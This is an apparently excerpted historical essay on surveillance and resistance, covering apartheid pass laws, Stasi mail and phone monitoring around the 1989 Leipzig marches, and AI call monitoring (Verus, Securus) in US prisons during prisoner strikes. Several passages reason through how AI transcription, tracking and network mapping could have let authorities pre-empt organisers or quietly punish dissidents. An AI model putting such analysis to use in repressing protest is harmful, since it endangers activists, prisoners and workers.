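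The organisers wanted more people to refuse than the police could arrest. In mid-1962 the police were making 49,000 arrests a month for pass offences and similar ones. At that rate, arresting five million adults once each would take more than eight years. If only one adult in a hundred refused, the police could arrest them all in about a month. The threshold problem is therefore acute for open refusal, because the first people to join can expect to go to jail, and in 1960 they could expect to be shot at.

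The migrants were somewhere in between. Each tried to avoid the police, but as a group they were no secret, since a minister could give their exact number. They needed no leader or agreed date because each gained from going whatever the others did, so it was hard to stop them by arresting organisers.

### Why the laws ended in 1986

Parliament repealed the 1952 law in 1986. Overcoming Apartheid describes the pass laws by then as increasingly expensive and ineffective. On this explanation, migrants forced the repeal by making the law too expensive to enforce.

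Protest is another possible explanation. After the 1976 uprising, which began in Soweto, the government appointed a commission that recommended dropping the 72-hour rule and making entry to the cities depend on jobs and housing instead. The government tried this in Pretoria in 1980. Arrests there fell from 44,874 in 1979 to 14,325, but local officials disliked the experiment and it ended the next year.

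Savage was writing two years before the repeal, but his figures point to the bleaker possibility that other controls had made street arrests for a missing book unnecessary. Prosecutions had been falling since the late 1960s while control got tighter. The government had stopped building family homes for Africans in many cities, fined employers who hired people without permits, and declared residents of "independent" Bantustans to be foreigners. In six weeks of 1981 it deported 3,666 people from Cape Town to one of these, the Transkei, with no right to go to court.

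All three explanations probably have some truth in them. The law that repealed the reference book was itself an identification act, and the government kept its separate population registers, merging them that same year into one covering all races.

### Replaying the pass laws with instant matching

If the bureau had been able to compare any fingerprint with the whole register in a second, as software now can, it would have had no backlog, and the man with nine books could not have obtained them. Police would also have made far fewer arrests of people who had left a valid book at home, because a fingerprint would have identified them. Farm workers would have lost the most, because they could no longer have thrown away a book with a farm stamp and applied as new people. The bureau would have found their first record when they applied again.

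Officers could have detected pasted-in pages, like Douglass's forged passes, only by checking them against an up-to-date list of permissions. With files nine months behind, an officer with a perfect fingerprint match would have known who a man was but seen only his out-of-date work permissions. Registration would also have stayed difficult in the countryside, where mobile teams sat idle because magistrates and farmers had overestimated how many people were left to register. But once nearly everyone was enrolled, a man whose fingerprints matched no record would have looked suspicious.

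Tracking would have found the migrants in Cape Town, whereas matching alone would still have required the police to stop each one. If a job in the city paid four times what a man could earn at home, he would need to stay free for only three months of the year to break even. If sensors found him in his first week, going would no longer pay, unless the police had no room to hold him or his employer persuaded them to leave him alone.

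The two powers together could also have eased the government's oldest difficulty, which was keeping just enough workers in the cities. Raids and checks on papers caught useful workers along with everybody else. With an accurate register and a record of who worked where, the government could have left alone the migrants employers wanted and deported their relatives. That would have been cheaper and quieter than 1,900 arrests a day, and I think the pass laws would probably have lasted longer as a result. People would still have hated them, and the uprising of 1976 began over schooling, a grievance that fingerprint scanners would not have removed.

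The date of the 1960 campaign was public, but by reading messages the government could have learned which organisers connected one township to another. The police could then have detained those organisers the week before the campaign, instead of detaining 20,000 people afterwards. If the government had also blocked the announcement, it might never have faced a crowd.

Once a crowd had formed, knowing everyone's name would have helped the government mainly afterwards, when it could have cancelled the participants' work permits, a few thousand at a time, without having to jail them. That would have been an easy and frightening way to punish one worker in a hundred, but doing it to most of the workforce would have shut the mines.

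## East Germany: opened letters, informers and church meetings

East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees to watch 16.5 million people, while South Africa's bureau had 130 officials working on fingerprints and fell hopelessly behind. The East German police probably came closer to near-total monitoring than anyone else has with human labour alone.

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, began work in 1950 to protect the rule of the communist party, the SED. In June 1953 half a million people joined a revolt, as Lohmann noted in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997), and Soviet troops helped to crush it. The Stasi had given the party no hint that it was coming, according to Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015). To prevent a repeat, the Stasi recruited more and more informers until the 1980s.

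The state also needed workers and was losing them. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) reports that about 2.7 million people, a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961. The Berlin Wall stopped most departures but also kept unhappy people in the country.

### Staff and informers

According to BStU, the agency that took charge of the Stasi's files, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers in the late 1980s, or one employee for every 180 inhabitants and one informer for every 87. Historians had earlier estimated 174,000 informers, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008). Lichter and colleagues use lower figures of 85,000 employees and 142,000 informers for the 1980s.

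The totals differ partly because "informer" covered several jobs. According to Stasi-Mediathek, 173,000 of the 189,000 informers belonged to departments that worked mainly inside the country. In Münkel's breakdown, more than 90,000 informers kept watch on their own workplace or field. Another 33,000 were openly loyal citizens who helped on the side, and Lichter and colleagues probably leave them out. About 30,000 entries were for people who lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox. Fewer than 4,000 informers worked inside circles the Stasi considered hostile.

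The men who betrayed Gabriel's plot in Virginia had volunteered, but the Stasi distrusted volunteers and preferred to choose its informers. An officer studied the candidate's character, interests and friends, asked for a handwritten pledge, and then met the informer regularly in a borrowed flat. Blackmail was rare because it produced unreliable reports. Unlike a microphone, an informer could quit. He could do so by telling a friend or a pastor about the arrangement, which made him useless to the Stasi, and many did in the 1980s.

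### Opening the mail

The post office had to hand over all mail, as Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Schaubild Postkontrolle* explains. Stasi employees in postal uniforms worked at the 15 district sorting offices, according to Stasi-Mediathek, in rooms that ordinary postal workers could not enter. They handled a letter in five steps:

1. A sorter picked it out by its address, its handwriting or some feature of the envelope.
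2. Someone opened it with steam, by hand or in a machine.
3. A reader checked the contents against a list of criteria and, if necessary, tested for secret writing.
4. If the letter seemed important, staff copied or filmed it and entered it in a card index.
5. They glued and pressed it shut and tried to return it to the mail within 12 hours.

Handwriting helped the Stasi trace anonymous authors. If it had an unsigned letter to a Western radio station, sorters could watch for the same handwriting on other envelopes, some of which would carry a return address. The surviving Bundesarchiv file *Kopien von Briefen aus der Postkontrolle und Klassifizierungsalgorithmen zur lateinischen Schreibschrift* holds copies of letters and rules for classifying cursive writing. Such rules let a clerk search by the shapes of written characters, much as the clerks in Pretoria searched by the patterns in fingerprints.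 Typed letters could also be traced, because typewriters wear unevenly and an examiner with a sample from the right machine could match a page to it.

The mail department had about 2,000 employees. A thesis written inside the Stasi put a reader's output at around 800 letters a day. Over an eight-hour shift, that allows 36 seconds to read each letter, whatever the handwriting, and decide whether it mattered. According to Münkel's book on the Stasi, it is doubtful that anyone could keep this up. In Leipzig, machines could open and close up to 1,000 letters a shift, but the district offices had too few staff to read that many. At the price used earlier for AI, a language model could read 800 letters of 300 words each for about three cents.

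### Tapping telephones

The Stasi sorted mail in bulk but tapped telephones only when another department named a person or a number. Technicians then connected the line to a listening post. Hidden microphones in homes took more work to install and needed separate approval, so the Stasi used them much less. By the late 1980s the equipment could pick up as many as 4,000 domestic calls at once, but the department responsible had just over 1,000 employees. Even if all of them had only listened, in three shifts, each would have had to follow 12 conversations at a time to cover all 4,000 calls. A further 2,900 people worked on calls to the West and on Western radio and telephone traffic.

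People who suspected monitoring glued their envelopes elaborately or used public telephones, some of which the Stasi also tapped. They often mistook a crackle on the line or a slow letter for a sign of the Stasi. In a popular joke, a man loses his telephone because he slandered the Stasi by repeatedly saying in calls that his phone was tapped. The Stasi could thus frighten people it had no time to listen to, but fear also made people say less that was useful to it.

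Party leaders then had to decide what to do about the information. From 1953 the Stasi wrote them secret reports on public opinion, shortages, escapes and opposition. In 1957 the party leader, Walter Ulbricht, complained that the reports on opinion spread the enemy's propaganda legally, and the Stasi cut them back for several years. In November 1989 Erich Mielke, the minister in charge of the Stasi, told parliament that its warnings had not always received attention. He had an obvious motive for blaming his colleagues, but Ulbricht's complaint shows that leaders had resisted unwelcome reports decades earlier. Faster reading would have produced more reports, but the leaders could still have ignored them.

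### Critics in the churches

Critics of the government had few places to meet except churches. The state had reluctantly given the Protestant church some autonomy, according to *To Talk Jesus Is to Talk Politics*, and the church was decentralised enough that a small group of pastors could host dissidents. Peace and environmental groups met there, whether or not their members were religious.

The Stasi monitored these meetings too. Informers such as Ibrahim Böhme, Monika Haeger and the lawyer Wolfgang Schnur reported on opposition groups for years and worked to split and paralyse them. Kimmey describes two competing histories of the church, one in which it sheltered the opposition and another in which the Stasi controlled it from the top. Both could be partly true, since a church official who reported to the Stasi did not necessarily stop a pastor from lending out a room.

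By 1989 the Stasi knew the opposition well. In an internal report that June, it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 active members nationwide. It had more informers assigned to infiltrate circles it considered hostile than there were known activists, although some of those informers were looking for spies.

The Stasi rarely arrested these activists, because political trials embarrassed a government that had come to want recognition abroad. East Germany had joined the United Nations in 1973 and signed the Helsinki agreement, which included human rights commitments, in 1975. The Stasi turned instead to what it called *Zersetzung*, or corrosion. Officers spread damaging stories about a person, arranged failures at work and set friends against each other, without revealing who was responsible.

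The courts mostly dealt with people who wanted to leave. Of the 2,572 people tried in 1988 after Stasi investigations, 1,173 were convicted of crossing the border illegally. Nearly 1,000 others were convicted of offences that the state used mainly against people who kept applying to emigrate.

### Leipzig, September and October 1989

People had met to pray for peace on Mondays at St Nicholas' Church in Leipzig since the early 1980s, so anyone who wanted to protest knew where and when to find others. Karl-Dieter Opp, a sociologist who studied the protests, called this a perfect focal point, a place where people can converge without arranging it. Opp and Gern (1993) argue in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation* that such existing ways of coordinating, together with political events, produced the large demonstrations.

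| Monday | Crowd | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | About 1,200 | Stasi agents tore down banners |
| 11 September | No reliable figure | Police arrested 120 people |
| 25 September | About 5,000 | Police blocked some roads, then stood by |
| 2 October | Up to 20,000 | Police used batons and dogs |
| 9 October | About 70,000, by the usual estimate | 8,000 security forces stood ready but did not attack |

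On 4 September the crowd outside the church carried banners calling for an open country with free people, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. The police avoided violence that day because Leipzig was holding its trade fair. A week later, after the fair, they arrested 120 people. Many activists got prison sentences of several months, and people across the country protested in solidarity.

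Police blocked the roads to the market on 25 September, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *First Monday demonstration on the city ring*. The crowd went the other way, met people waiting in the side streets and marched along the ring road around the centre. The police were evidently surprised and did nothing.

On 2 October the marchers pushed through a police line and met officers with helmets, shields and dogs, who used the worst violence Leipzig had yet seen, according to Runde Ecke Leipzig's *20,000 demonstrators on the city ring*. The local party newspaper called the marchers hooligans. On 7 October police also used massive force against demonstrators at the state's fortieth anniversary. Two days later more than three times as many people marched in Leipzig as the week before. According to a city press release quoted by Europe for Visitors, the security forces had expected a few ringleaders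 but found a large part of the population, too many to disperse by force.

Granovetter's rioters join when the crowd is big enough to make joining safe. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, adds that people learn from the size of the crowd. Each East German knew how badly the regime had treated him, but not whether his experience was typical. Every turnout revealed some of what other people knew, and that changed how many came the next Monday. In Lohmann's theory, how surprising a turnout is matters more than its size. A march by known dissidents reveals little because they would have marched anyway, while one with many moderates suggests that discontent is widespread. When 5,000 people marched two weeks after the mass arrests, others in Leipzig learned that the arrests had not stopped the protests.

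A small example in Lohmann's 1997 article shows how much depends on expectations. Ten people live under a regime that falls if at least three of them protest. Each has a private cost of protesting, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and would gain 1 from a new regime. Everyone protests if their cost is below a cutoff, c. Someone whose cost is exactly c must be indifferent, so c has to equal the chance that exactly two of the other nine protest, which makes that person's choice decisive. This gives 36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c, which has three solutions:

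| Cutoff | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.036 | 0.5% |
| 0.282 | 57% |

The same ten people, with the same range of costs, can be completely passive or more likely than not to overthrow the regime, depending on what they expect of one another. A controller that knew everyone's private costs would still have to find out what they expected of one another.

Opp thinks, based on surveys from 1990, that the real protesters overestimated their chances. Lohmann objects that by then everybody knew the protests had succeeded, which could have affected what the protesters remembered. The argument is about beliefs that formed within a few weeks, and years of files on committed dissidents would have revealed little about those beliefs.

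### What the numbers say about informers and protest

Counties with more informers may have differed in other ways, for example by having more dissidents to watch. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. Each Stasi district office chose its own methods, so some recruited far more informers than others, while officials in Berlin decided almost everything else. To isolate the part of a county's informer density that came from the district office's policy, the researchers used the density in the rest of the district.

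On average, 0.38% of a county's population were informers who actively spied. Where that share was one standard deviation (0.14 percentage points) higher, people's trust in strangers after reunification was a tenth of a standard deviation lower. They also earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. These estimates compare outcomes years later in more and less heavily watched places. The study did not measure whether informers prevented protest in 1989.

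Lower trust should make it harder to organise in secret, but surveillance can provoke open protest. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, a study of communist Poland, found that secret police surveillance led to more protests and less sabotage. The study used the Catholic church's assignment of priests to parishes, some of whom were spies, to separate the effect of surveillance from its causes, as PoliSciData explains. Surveillance made people angry and gave them a reason to prove their loyalty in public. One dissident whose friends suspected him of spying went on hunger strike to show he wasn't.

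The Polish result may not apply to East Germany, because Poland had a much stronger opposition. Simply comparing protests with informer numbers within East Germany would not settle the question, because the Stasi adjusted to local threats. *The Price of Collaboration* argues, for example, that secret police may respond to foreign broadcasts that undermine support for the regime. Yet the Polish finding fits Leipzig, where people could march beside strangers they would never have confided in.

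Trust helped the protests spread between towns. In *Networks of Dissent*, Buggle, Deter and Lange traced the education and jobs of more than 1,600 Protestant pastors to see which towns had personal ties. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025), they compared these ties with weekly protest records from 645 towns. A town's chance of having a protest rose by 4.9 percentage points, or more than 60%, the week after a protest in a town it had ties to. They concluded that without the pastors' ties there would have been 380 protests in the ten weeks of the revolution instead of 566.

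The researchers used only the ties from pastors' first jobs, which church authorities usually assigned, because political pastors might later have chosen to live in rebellious towns. The ties mattered most in towns far from Leipzig, where news arrived less easily. These were oral networks between people who had known each other for years, so someone opening their letters would have missed much of what they said.

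### Replaying 1989 with AI

Authentication would have changed little, because the activists used their own names and the Stasi already knew them.

Reading everyone's communications would have told the Stasi about people beyond the activists it already knew. The crowd on 25 September was twice the number of activists the Stasi had counted in the whole country, so most of the marchers were probably people it had never taken seriously. At the prices used earlier, transcribing and reading everything 16.5 million people say in a year would cost about $95 million, or roughly $1,050 for each Stasi employee. That excludes the cost of microphones, but most people now carry one in their phone. *Lessons from the Stasi* (Coombes, 2015) quotes a former officer who said that being able to switch those on remotely would have been "a dream come true".

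With that coverage, the Stasi could have heard thousands of people asking each other whether they were going on Monday. It would have had a fair estimate of the crowd by Sunday night, and the police would not have been surprised on 25 September. They could have closed the ring road or stopped trains into the city. The Stasi would also have learned which pastors connected one town to another.

Tracking could have given the state a list of everyone on the ring road by the next morning. The state already punished people without arresting them, by refusing them a promotion or a university place, and it could probably have done this to 5,000 people in a week. By 9 October it would have had to punish about 70,000, in a city of roughly half a million, and many of them worked in factories that could not easily replace them. The state would therefore have had about two weeks to stop the marches by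 tracking people.

### Was information what the regime lacked?

In *‘The Sentinel State’*, an interview by Kuo, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that preventing resistance takes fewer resources and works better than crushing it. Once a crowd has formed, a dictator has to rely on soldiers who may not obey. If that is right, the Stasi acted too late, and earlier arrests might have kept the marches small.

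But the Stasi already knew who the organisers were, where they met and on which day of the week. It didn't need better information to lock the church or detain its pastors. Its arrests on 11 September set off protests elsewhere. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, found that political imprisonment in East Germany made protest in 1989 more likely. They argue that prison brought dissidents together and gave future leaders credibility.

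The revolt of 1953 is also evidence against the idea that information decided the outcome. The Stasi had no warning of it, but the regime survived because Soviet troops intervened. In 1989 the regime fell even though the Stasi had years of warning. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had made it much less likely that Moscow would send troops again, and the East German leadership did not order its own forces to shoot in Leipzig. By mid-October the leaders who opposed violence had prevailed.

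Open borders also mattered, although the Berlin Wall opened too late to explain the early marches. The Leipzig demonstrations had peaked at more than 300,000 people three days before it opened on 9 November. Tens of thousands had left that summer through Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, and their departure encouraged those at home to protest openly. An AI that predicted each departure would have been useful only if someone had still been willing and able to close the escape routes.

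Better information would therefore probably not have saved the regime in October 1989. It might have helped more in earlier years, when the Stasi was willing to act against its critics but wanted to avoid visible arrests. Zersetzung required officers to study each target's friendships, ambitions and weaknesses in detail, which limited how many people they could use it on. An AI that had read everyone's letters could have suggested a different setback, such as a blocked promotion, for each of the 2,500 activists and for the pastors and workers who were starting to listen to them. Foreign governments might protest when a dissident went to prison, but they would have been unlikely to hear about these setbacks.

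## American prisons: recorded calls and organised strikes

The Stasi had too few listeners to follow every call it could tap, but an American prison can now buy software that covers every call on its official phones. Prison staff also already have more control over prisoners than the Stasi had over East Germans, because they know who each prisoner is, count everyone several times a day and keep them all confined. Prisoners have nevertheless organised strikes that spread across whole states. Many of them cook, clean and do the laundry for little or no pay, so a prison has trouble running when they stop working.

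Prisons routinely record calls. Under the Alabama Department of Corrections regulation *Inmate Telephone System* (2023), every prison has phones that monitor and record calls, and each prisoner uses a personal code. Robert Hood, a former warden, said staff used to check a very small share of calls, usually after a crime (Francescani, 2019, *US prisons and jails using AI to mass-monitor millions of inmate calls*). At Walla Walla penitentiary in Washington, officers in the towers spent their nights listening to calls. John Shaffer, who worked in Pennsylvania prisons for 31 years, said such monitoring never really worked.

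### Verus, Securus and voice matching

LEO Technologies, founded in 2016, began selling its Verus system to prisons and jails in 2017. Verus downloads recorded calls, transcribes them with Amazon's software, and flags calls that contain words investigators have chosen. A LEO analyst, often a retired police officer, reviews the flagged calls and passes on anything useful. The analysts keep adding local slang to the word list, since an AK-47 is called a "stick" in Alabama prisons and a "chopper" elsewhere.

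Searching every call means police don't have to guess which prisoner to listen to, as a 2019 case shows. Police in Montgomery, Alabama, got a tip about a truck that might have been involved in the disappearance of Aniah Blanchard, a student. Someone added "truck" to the city jail's list of keywords. The next day Verus flagged a call in which a man jailed on unrelated charges talked at length about the disappearance, according to Yellowhammer News' *Technology that led to recoveries of Aniah Blanchard, Kamille ‘Cupcake’ McKinney*.

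In 2019 Verus cost $500,000 to $600,000 a year for a prison of about 1,000 people. Florida later paid far less per prisoner, at $2.5 million to monitor up to 50 million minutes of calls from August 2023 to June 2024 (Garcia 2023, *Fla. DoC using AI to transcribe prisoner phone calls*). That is about $31 for each of the state's 80,000 prisoners, or $3 per hour of calls. The hourly price is 30 to 300 times what I assumed earlier for transcription, but it also covers people watching the results around the clock.

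Florida's contract also suggests that prisoners say little on official phones. Its fifty million minutes come to less than two minutes per prisoner per day, including the time when the other person is talking. If Florida's prisoners talk for the average 85 minutes a day, at least 97% of what they say does not go through those phones.

In 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons signed a five-year contract with LEO for more than $106 million, according to Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* (2026). At the time, LEO said Verus was running in more than 250 facilities and had processed 4.2 billion minutes of communications.

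Securus, one of the two main companies that run prison phone systems, has built its own language model. It trained one version on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and in 2025 was piloting a broader one at sites it would not name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. The model can also analyse video calls, texts and emails, and human agents decide whether to act on what it flags. Unlike a keyword search, it might recognise a plan that two people discuss in ordinary words. Prisoners paid for their calls and knew that Securus recorded them, but they probably did not know that it was training a model on them.

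Neither system helps much if the caller uses another prisoner's code. In July 2026 LEO Technologies (2026) announced Verus Voice AI, which compares the voice on a call with that of the code's owner. The same kind of check would have exposed Frederick Douglass's borrowed sailor's papers. It suits prisons because there are few possible callers and staff have long recordings of most of them.

LEO promised that qualified staff would review every match, but its announcement gave no error rates. Stan (2026), in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, found a broader offer on the company's product page, where LEO invited agencies to upload any voice sample and search for it across all conversations. Such a search could also identify relatives and friends outside prison. A few years earlier, LEO had defended Verus by saying it was not a biometric tool.

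### What the prisons found

| Place and period | Calls screened | Reported results | Calls per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson County, Alabama, 2018 | Over 4 million | 118 criminal reports | 34,000 |
| Suffolk County, New York, April 2019 to May 2020 | Over 2.5 million | 96 intelligence reports | 26,000 |
| Georgia state prisons, March 2020 to April 2021 | Over 7.5 million | 1,612 calls with evidence of crime | 4,700 |

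The Georgia figures come from a LEO news release and the Jefferson County ones from an article full of praise from the company's customers. Asher-Schapiro and Sherfinski got the Suffolk figures from county documents for *AI surveillance takes U.S. prisons by storm*. A report can cover several calls, so the rows are not strictly comparable. None of the sources gives the number of calls that Verus flagged for no good reason, so nobody can calculate its false-alarm rate from them.

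Some of the catches were plainly valuable. In Suffolk, Verus flagged a call in which a prisoner allegedly threatened to kill a judge and a prosecutor. In Birmingham, Alabama, a prisoner asked relatives to fetch a locked case from his towed car and told them the code, but the police got to the drugs inside first. LEO also claims to have helped prevent dozens of suicide attempts. Officials who use Verus back this up, but some of their praise appears in advertising. *The Verus Platform* (Coulter, 2026), an article LEO paid for, quotes a former head of Alabama's prisons calling voice matching a game changer.

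Jails also used Verus to protect themselves. In Suffolk, it scanned up to 600,000 minutes of calls a month and flagged one in which a prisoner told his father that the jail was hiding a COVID outbreak and talked about contacting the media. A report on the call went to nearly a dozen jail staff and LEO employees. In Calhoun County, Alabama, staff searched for calls in which prisoners said the jail was clean, because the sheriff hoped to use them to defend against lawsuits. LEO's chief operating officer then cited this in a sales pitch to the Cook County jail in Chicago.

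Other searches were likely to catch innocent people. Suffolk officials looked for "mara", a Spanish word that can mean a gang or a group of friends, and according to jail records, Verus also picked up calls containing the Spanish word for lawyer. A 2020 study cited by GCN (2021) found that speech-to-text programs were especially inaccurate with Black speakers, who are overrepresented in prison. Calls to lawyers are supposed to be private, but Securus mistakenly recorded about 324 of them in New York between late 2020 and early 2021, out of about 700,000 calls analysed, according to Signal Cleveland.

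### Georgia, December 2010

Georgia law barred the state from paying prisoners for most work. Li (2010) reports in *Georgia prisoner strike comes out of lockdown* that budget cuts in early 2010 led wardens to put three people in cells built for one. That summer the prisons took away cigarettes, and one prisoner told the New York Times that this got people talking.

The organisers chose a date and texted influential prisoners elsewhere. According to a Times report reproduced by Han, they had the numbers from their own time in other prisons or from people outside. Spak (2010) reported in *Inmates Use Contraband Phones, Texts to Stage Strike* that prisoners estimated about one in ten of them had a phone. The organisers made sure that every dormitory in the participating prisons had at least one phone. Its owner told the others, so most strikers could hear of the plan without using a phone themselves.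 Gangs that normally fought each other agreed to take part.

On 9 December prisoners in at least six or seven prisons stayed in their cells and refused to work. Organisers said thousands took part, but The Marshall Project (2016) notes that official numbers are difficult to confirm. Li reports that the strike surprised prison officials, who had been expecting a riot or a lawsuit. The department claimed it had ordered a lockdown to forestall the strike, but a prisoner told the Times, "We locked ourselves down." The Kenyon Review (2010) describes staff beating strikers and turning off the heat and hot water.

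According to Crooks and Liars (2010), the organisers had planned a one-day strike, but it lasted six days. Prisoners then decided to leave their cells to use the law library and sue for improvements. Cardinale (2010) found in *U.S.: Prisoners Coordinate Statewide Strike via Cellphones* that some still refused to come out or go to work.

### The national strike of 2016

Two Alabama prisoners, Melvin Ray and Robert Earl Council, learned from the strike in Georgia. Both had studied law at Holman prison and lived on the same block as Richard Lake, who had helped found a prisoners' movement there in the 1970s. The state then transferred both men to St. Clair prison, where phones were easier to get, and in 2013 they founded the Free Alabama Movement. Ross and Thomas write in *Alabama Rising* that the two had noticed how Georgia's officials shaped the news about the strike. They therefore used phones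 both to reach other prisoners and to show the public what the prisons looked like.

The movement led strikes in Alabama in 2014, and in 2015 it circulated a manifesto urging prisoners everywhere to stop working. Similar groups formed in Mississippi, Ohio and Virginia. A national strike began on 9 September 2016 and reached 24 states. Labor Notes' *'Society Has Shut Down On Us'* says the strike lasted ten days.

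Ross and Thomas write that as many as 57,000 prisoners at 46 facilities took part in the strike. That number probably overstates participation. Prism gives 57,000 as the number of people held at 31 facilities that reported a strike, a lockdown or suspensions lasting at least a day. A lockdown confines everyone, including people who did not intend to strike.

Officials in many places punished the strikers. Each state runs its own prisons, so no single official could have settled the strike. Afterwards organisers began to doubt that refusing work was enough. People in solitary confinement have no jobs to refuse, and those close to release could lose the time they had earned off their sentences. In the next national strike, in 2018, prisoners could take part by fasting or boycotting the prison shop.

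### Alabama, September 2022

Before dawn on 26 September 2022, prisoners due to start work in Alabama's prison kitchens refused to go. The corrections department confirmed that day that the strike had reached all 14 of its major prisons, which held almost 17,000 people. Thousands refused work, but nobody outside knew exactly how many, according to The Marshall Project's *Alabama Said Prison Strike Was ‘Under Control.’*

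The strikers wanted shorter sentences and easier parole. They had planned for months through what Ross and Thomas call a communication tree, which linked the prisons to each other and to supporters outside. Council explained that gang leaders met the leaders of religious groups, reached an agreement and took it back to their own members. The agreement mattered once officials began punishing everyone, because collective punishment often turns prisoners against whoever started the trouble. In this strike, nobody attacked the organisers.

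K. Shaun Traywick, an activist known as Swift Justice, lived in an honor dorm, where prisoners have privileges to lose. Such prisoners should have high thresholds in Granovetter's sense, meaning that they would strike only after many others had. Traywick had expected them to be the weakest part of the strike and was shocked when they joined. They also did the cooking, cleaning and laundry, so the prison would be hurt most by losing their labor.

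The department cut meals from three a day to two and cancelled visits. It said it had no one to cook, but the prisoners' lawyer told a court that, according to a memo at one prison, the smaller meals would continue until the strike ended. Officials also brought in prisoners from work-release centres, who said they could lose their places if they refused. Council posted a video of one of these prisoners describing what had happened. Less than two hours later, guards beat him and put him in solitary confinement, Labor Notes reported.

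On the fifth day Governor Kay Ivey said the prisons were well under control. Phone footage showed rubbish piling up in dormitories and walkways. The department had little more than half of the 3,326 employees the legislature had authorised in 2018, and a prisoner said officers were working 16-hour days.

Five prisons were still completely shut after a week. The strike lasted three weeks in at least five prisons before everyone went back to work, with none of the demands met. Organisers called the return to work a pause. Another strike was planned for March 2023 but failed because of divisions within the communication tree.

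### Did the striking prisons have AI monitoring?

LEO began selling Verus in 2017, so the prisons where prisoners went on strike in 2010 and 2016 cannot have had it then. Georgia's prisons started using it in March 2020, nearly ten years after the strike there. Securus began building its AI tools in 2023. Accounts of the two earlier strikes mention no other AI system for monitoring calls.

The public record doesn't settle the question for Alabama in 2022. In late 2019, Verus was running in several of the state's county jails, but LEO was only in talks with the state prison department. In 2026, legislator Chris England said the department had paid LEO $4.5 million to $5 million without the contract going before the committee that reviews such deals, according to Alabama Political Reporter's *Lawmakers challenge ADOC over cancelled YesCare contract* (2026). He did not say when the payments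 began. More records might be hard to get, because state auditors had to subpoena the department for some records, as Holmes (2026) reported in *Audit of Alabama prisons finds need for "fundamental change"*.

So none of these strikes is a clear test of whether AI monitoring of calls prevents strikes. The Alabama strike is evidence about Verus only if the prisons there had it, and in that case Verus failed to prevent a strike in all 14 of them.

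### What the official phones could have revealed

Even when humans did the monitoring, organisers had reason to avoid the official phones, because every call opened with a warning that it could be recorded. Shaffer thinks people buy contraband phones partly to avoid being recorded. Better monitoring of official calls should therefore push more of the planning onto contraband phones and into face-to-face conversation.

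Yet prisoners would probably mention a big strike on the official phones. Suppose 1,000 prisoners know the date and each has a 1 in 200 chance of mentioning it on a recorded call. The chance that none of them does is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Prisoners often reveal far more damaging things on these calls. With Verus, Georgia's officials would probably have known in December 2010 that prisoners were planning something.

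It is less clear what officials could have done about a strike. In 2017 Florida locked down nearly 100,000 prisoners because officials feared they would act in support of a march for prisoners' rights. Prisoners in lockdown mostly can't go to work, so the state lost much of the labour it would have lost in a strike. Arresting a few organisers in advance would disrupt less work, but officials would need to know who connected one prison to another. Software that maps who calls whom might identify those people, if they used the official phones.

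A strike also needs secrecy only until it starts, after which the organisers want everyone to hear about it. The news can draw in prisoners elsewhere, and people outside can press the government only if they know about the strike. During the Alabama strike, dozens of men in other Southern states discussed in group chats whether they could do the same. A prison strike is like the refusal to carry pass books in South Africa, and unlike an escape, in that it benefits from publicity once it has begun.

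### How much power the strikers had

The department depended on its prisoners' labour, yet it made no concessions. One reason is that the work served mainly the prisoners. A strike by cooks on a plantation or in a mine's hostel reduces the owner's output, because hungry labourers produce less. When prison cooks strike, the other prisoners eat two cold meals a day, but the department loses no output. It has to pay overtime and put up with bad publicity, but it can do so for longer than prisoners can comfortably go hungry.

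The strikers were also putting pressure on the wrong people. Most of their demands required the legislature to change the law, as prisoners themselves acknowledged, but legislators were not directly affected when prisoners stopped cooking and collecting rubbish. A power-plant crew that refused to work for an AI would have more leverage, because the AI itself would lose electricity.

Still, the strike hurt the department enough for it to retaliate. Half its staff was missing, so it was relying on prisoners for jobs that employees might otherwise have done.

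### If the prisons had controlled every phone

Alabama treats a prisoner's possession of a mobile phone as a felony, according to the Alabama Department of Corrections' *About ADOC*, but prisoners still get them. In Georgia, some prisoners bought theirs from guards. The US Justice Department has spent years testing ways to detect the phones, but by 2019 it had found no affordable method that avoided the risk of jamming the phones of people nearby.

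If Alabama had removed every unofficial phone before 2022 and used Verus to monitor everything on the official ones, little would have changed within a single prison, because people who share a dormitory can talk. Prisoners at Holman organised a unified work strike in 1974 without mobile phones.

With unofficial phones under control, getting all 14 prisons to strike on the same day would have been much harder. Visitors and transferred prisoners could still have carried news, as they did before phones, but organisers would have had fewer ways to send it and no quick way to confirm that it had arrived. Connecting 14 prisons takes at least 13 links. If there are only 13, and each independently has a 90% chance of working, a message reaches every prison only 25% of the time (0.9¹³). Giving each link a second, independent route that is just as reliable raises this to 88% (0.99¹³). Unofficial phones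 made extra routes easy to add, and controlling the phones would have removed most of those routes.

A strike in a few prisons is easier to break than one in all of them, because the department can bring in cooks from prisons that aren't on strike. It can also move the strikers, but transfers can help prisoners organise. Ray and Council founded their movement after the state moved them both to St. Clair, and Georgia's organisers used contacts they had made in other prisons. Solitary confinement is safer for the department, but Council has kept organising despite spending most of the past decade in solitary.

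Controlling the phones would also have hidden most of what the public saw of the strike. Prism reports that before the national strike of 2018, prison associations recommended disinformation campaigns to discourage prisoners from joining. Without footage from inside, reporters would have had little evidence to check the governor's statement that everything was under control. Some news would still have got out through lawyers, whose calls and visits are meant to be private, and through relatives, who would have noticed their visits had been cancelled.

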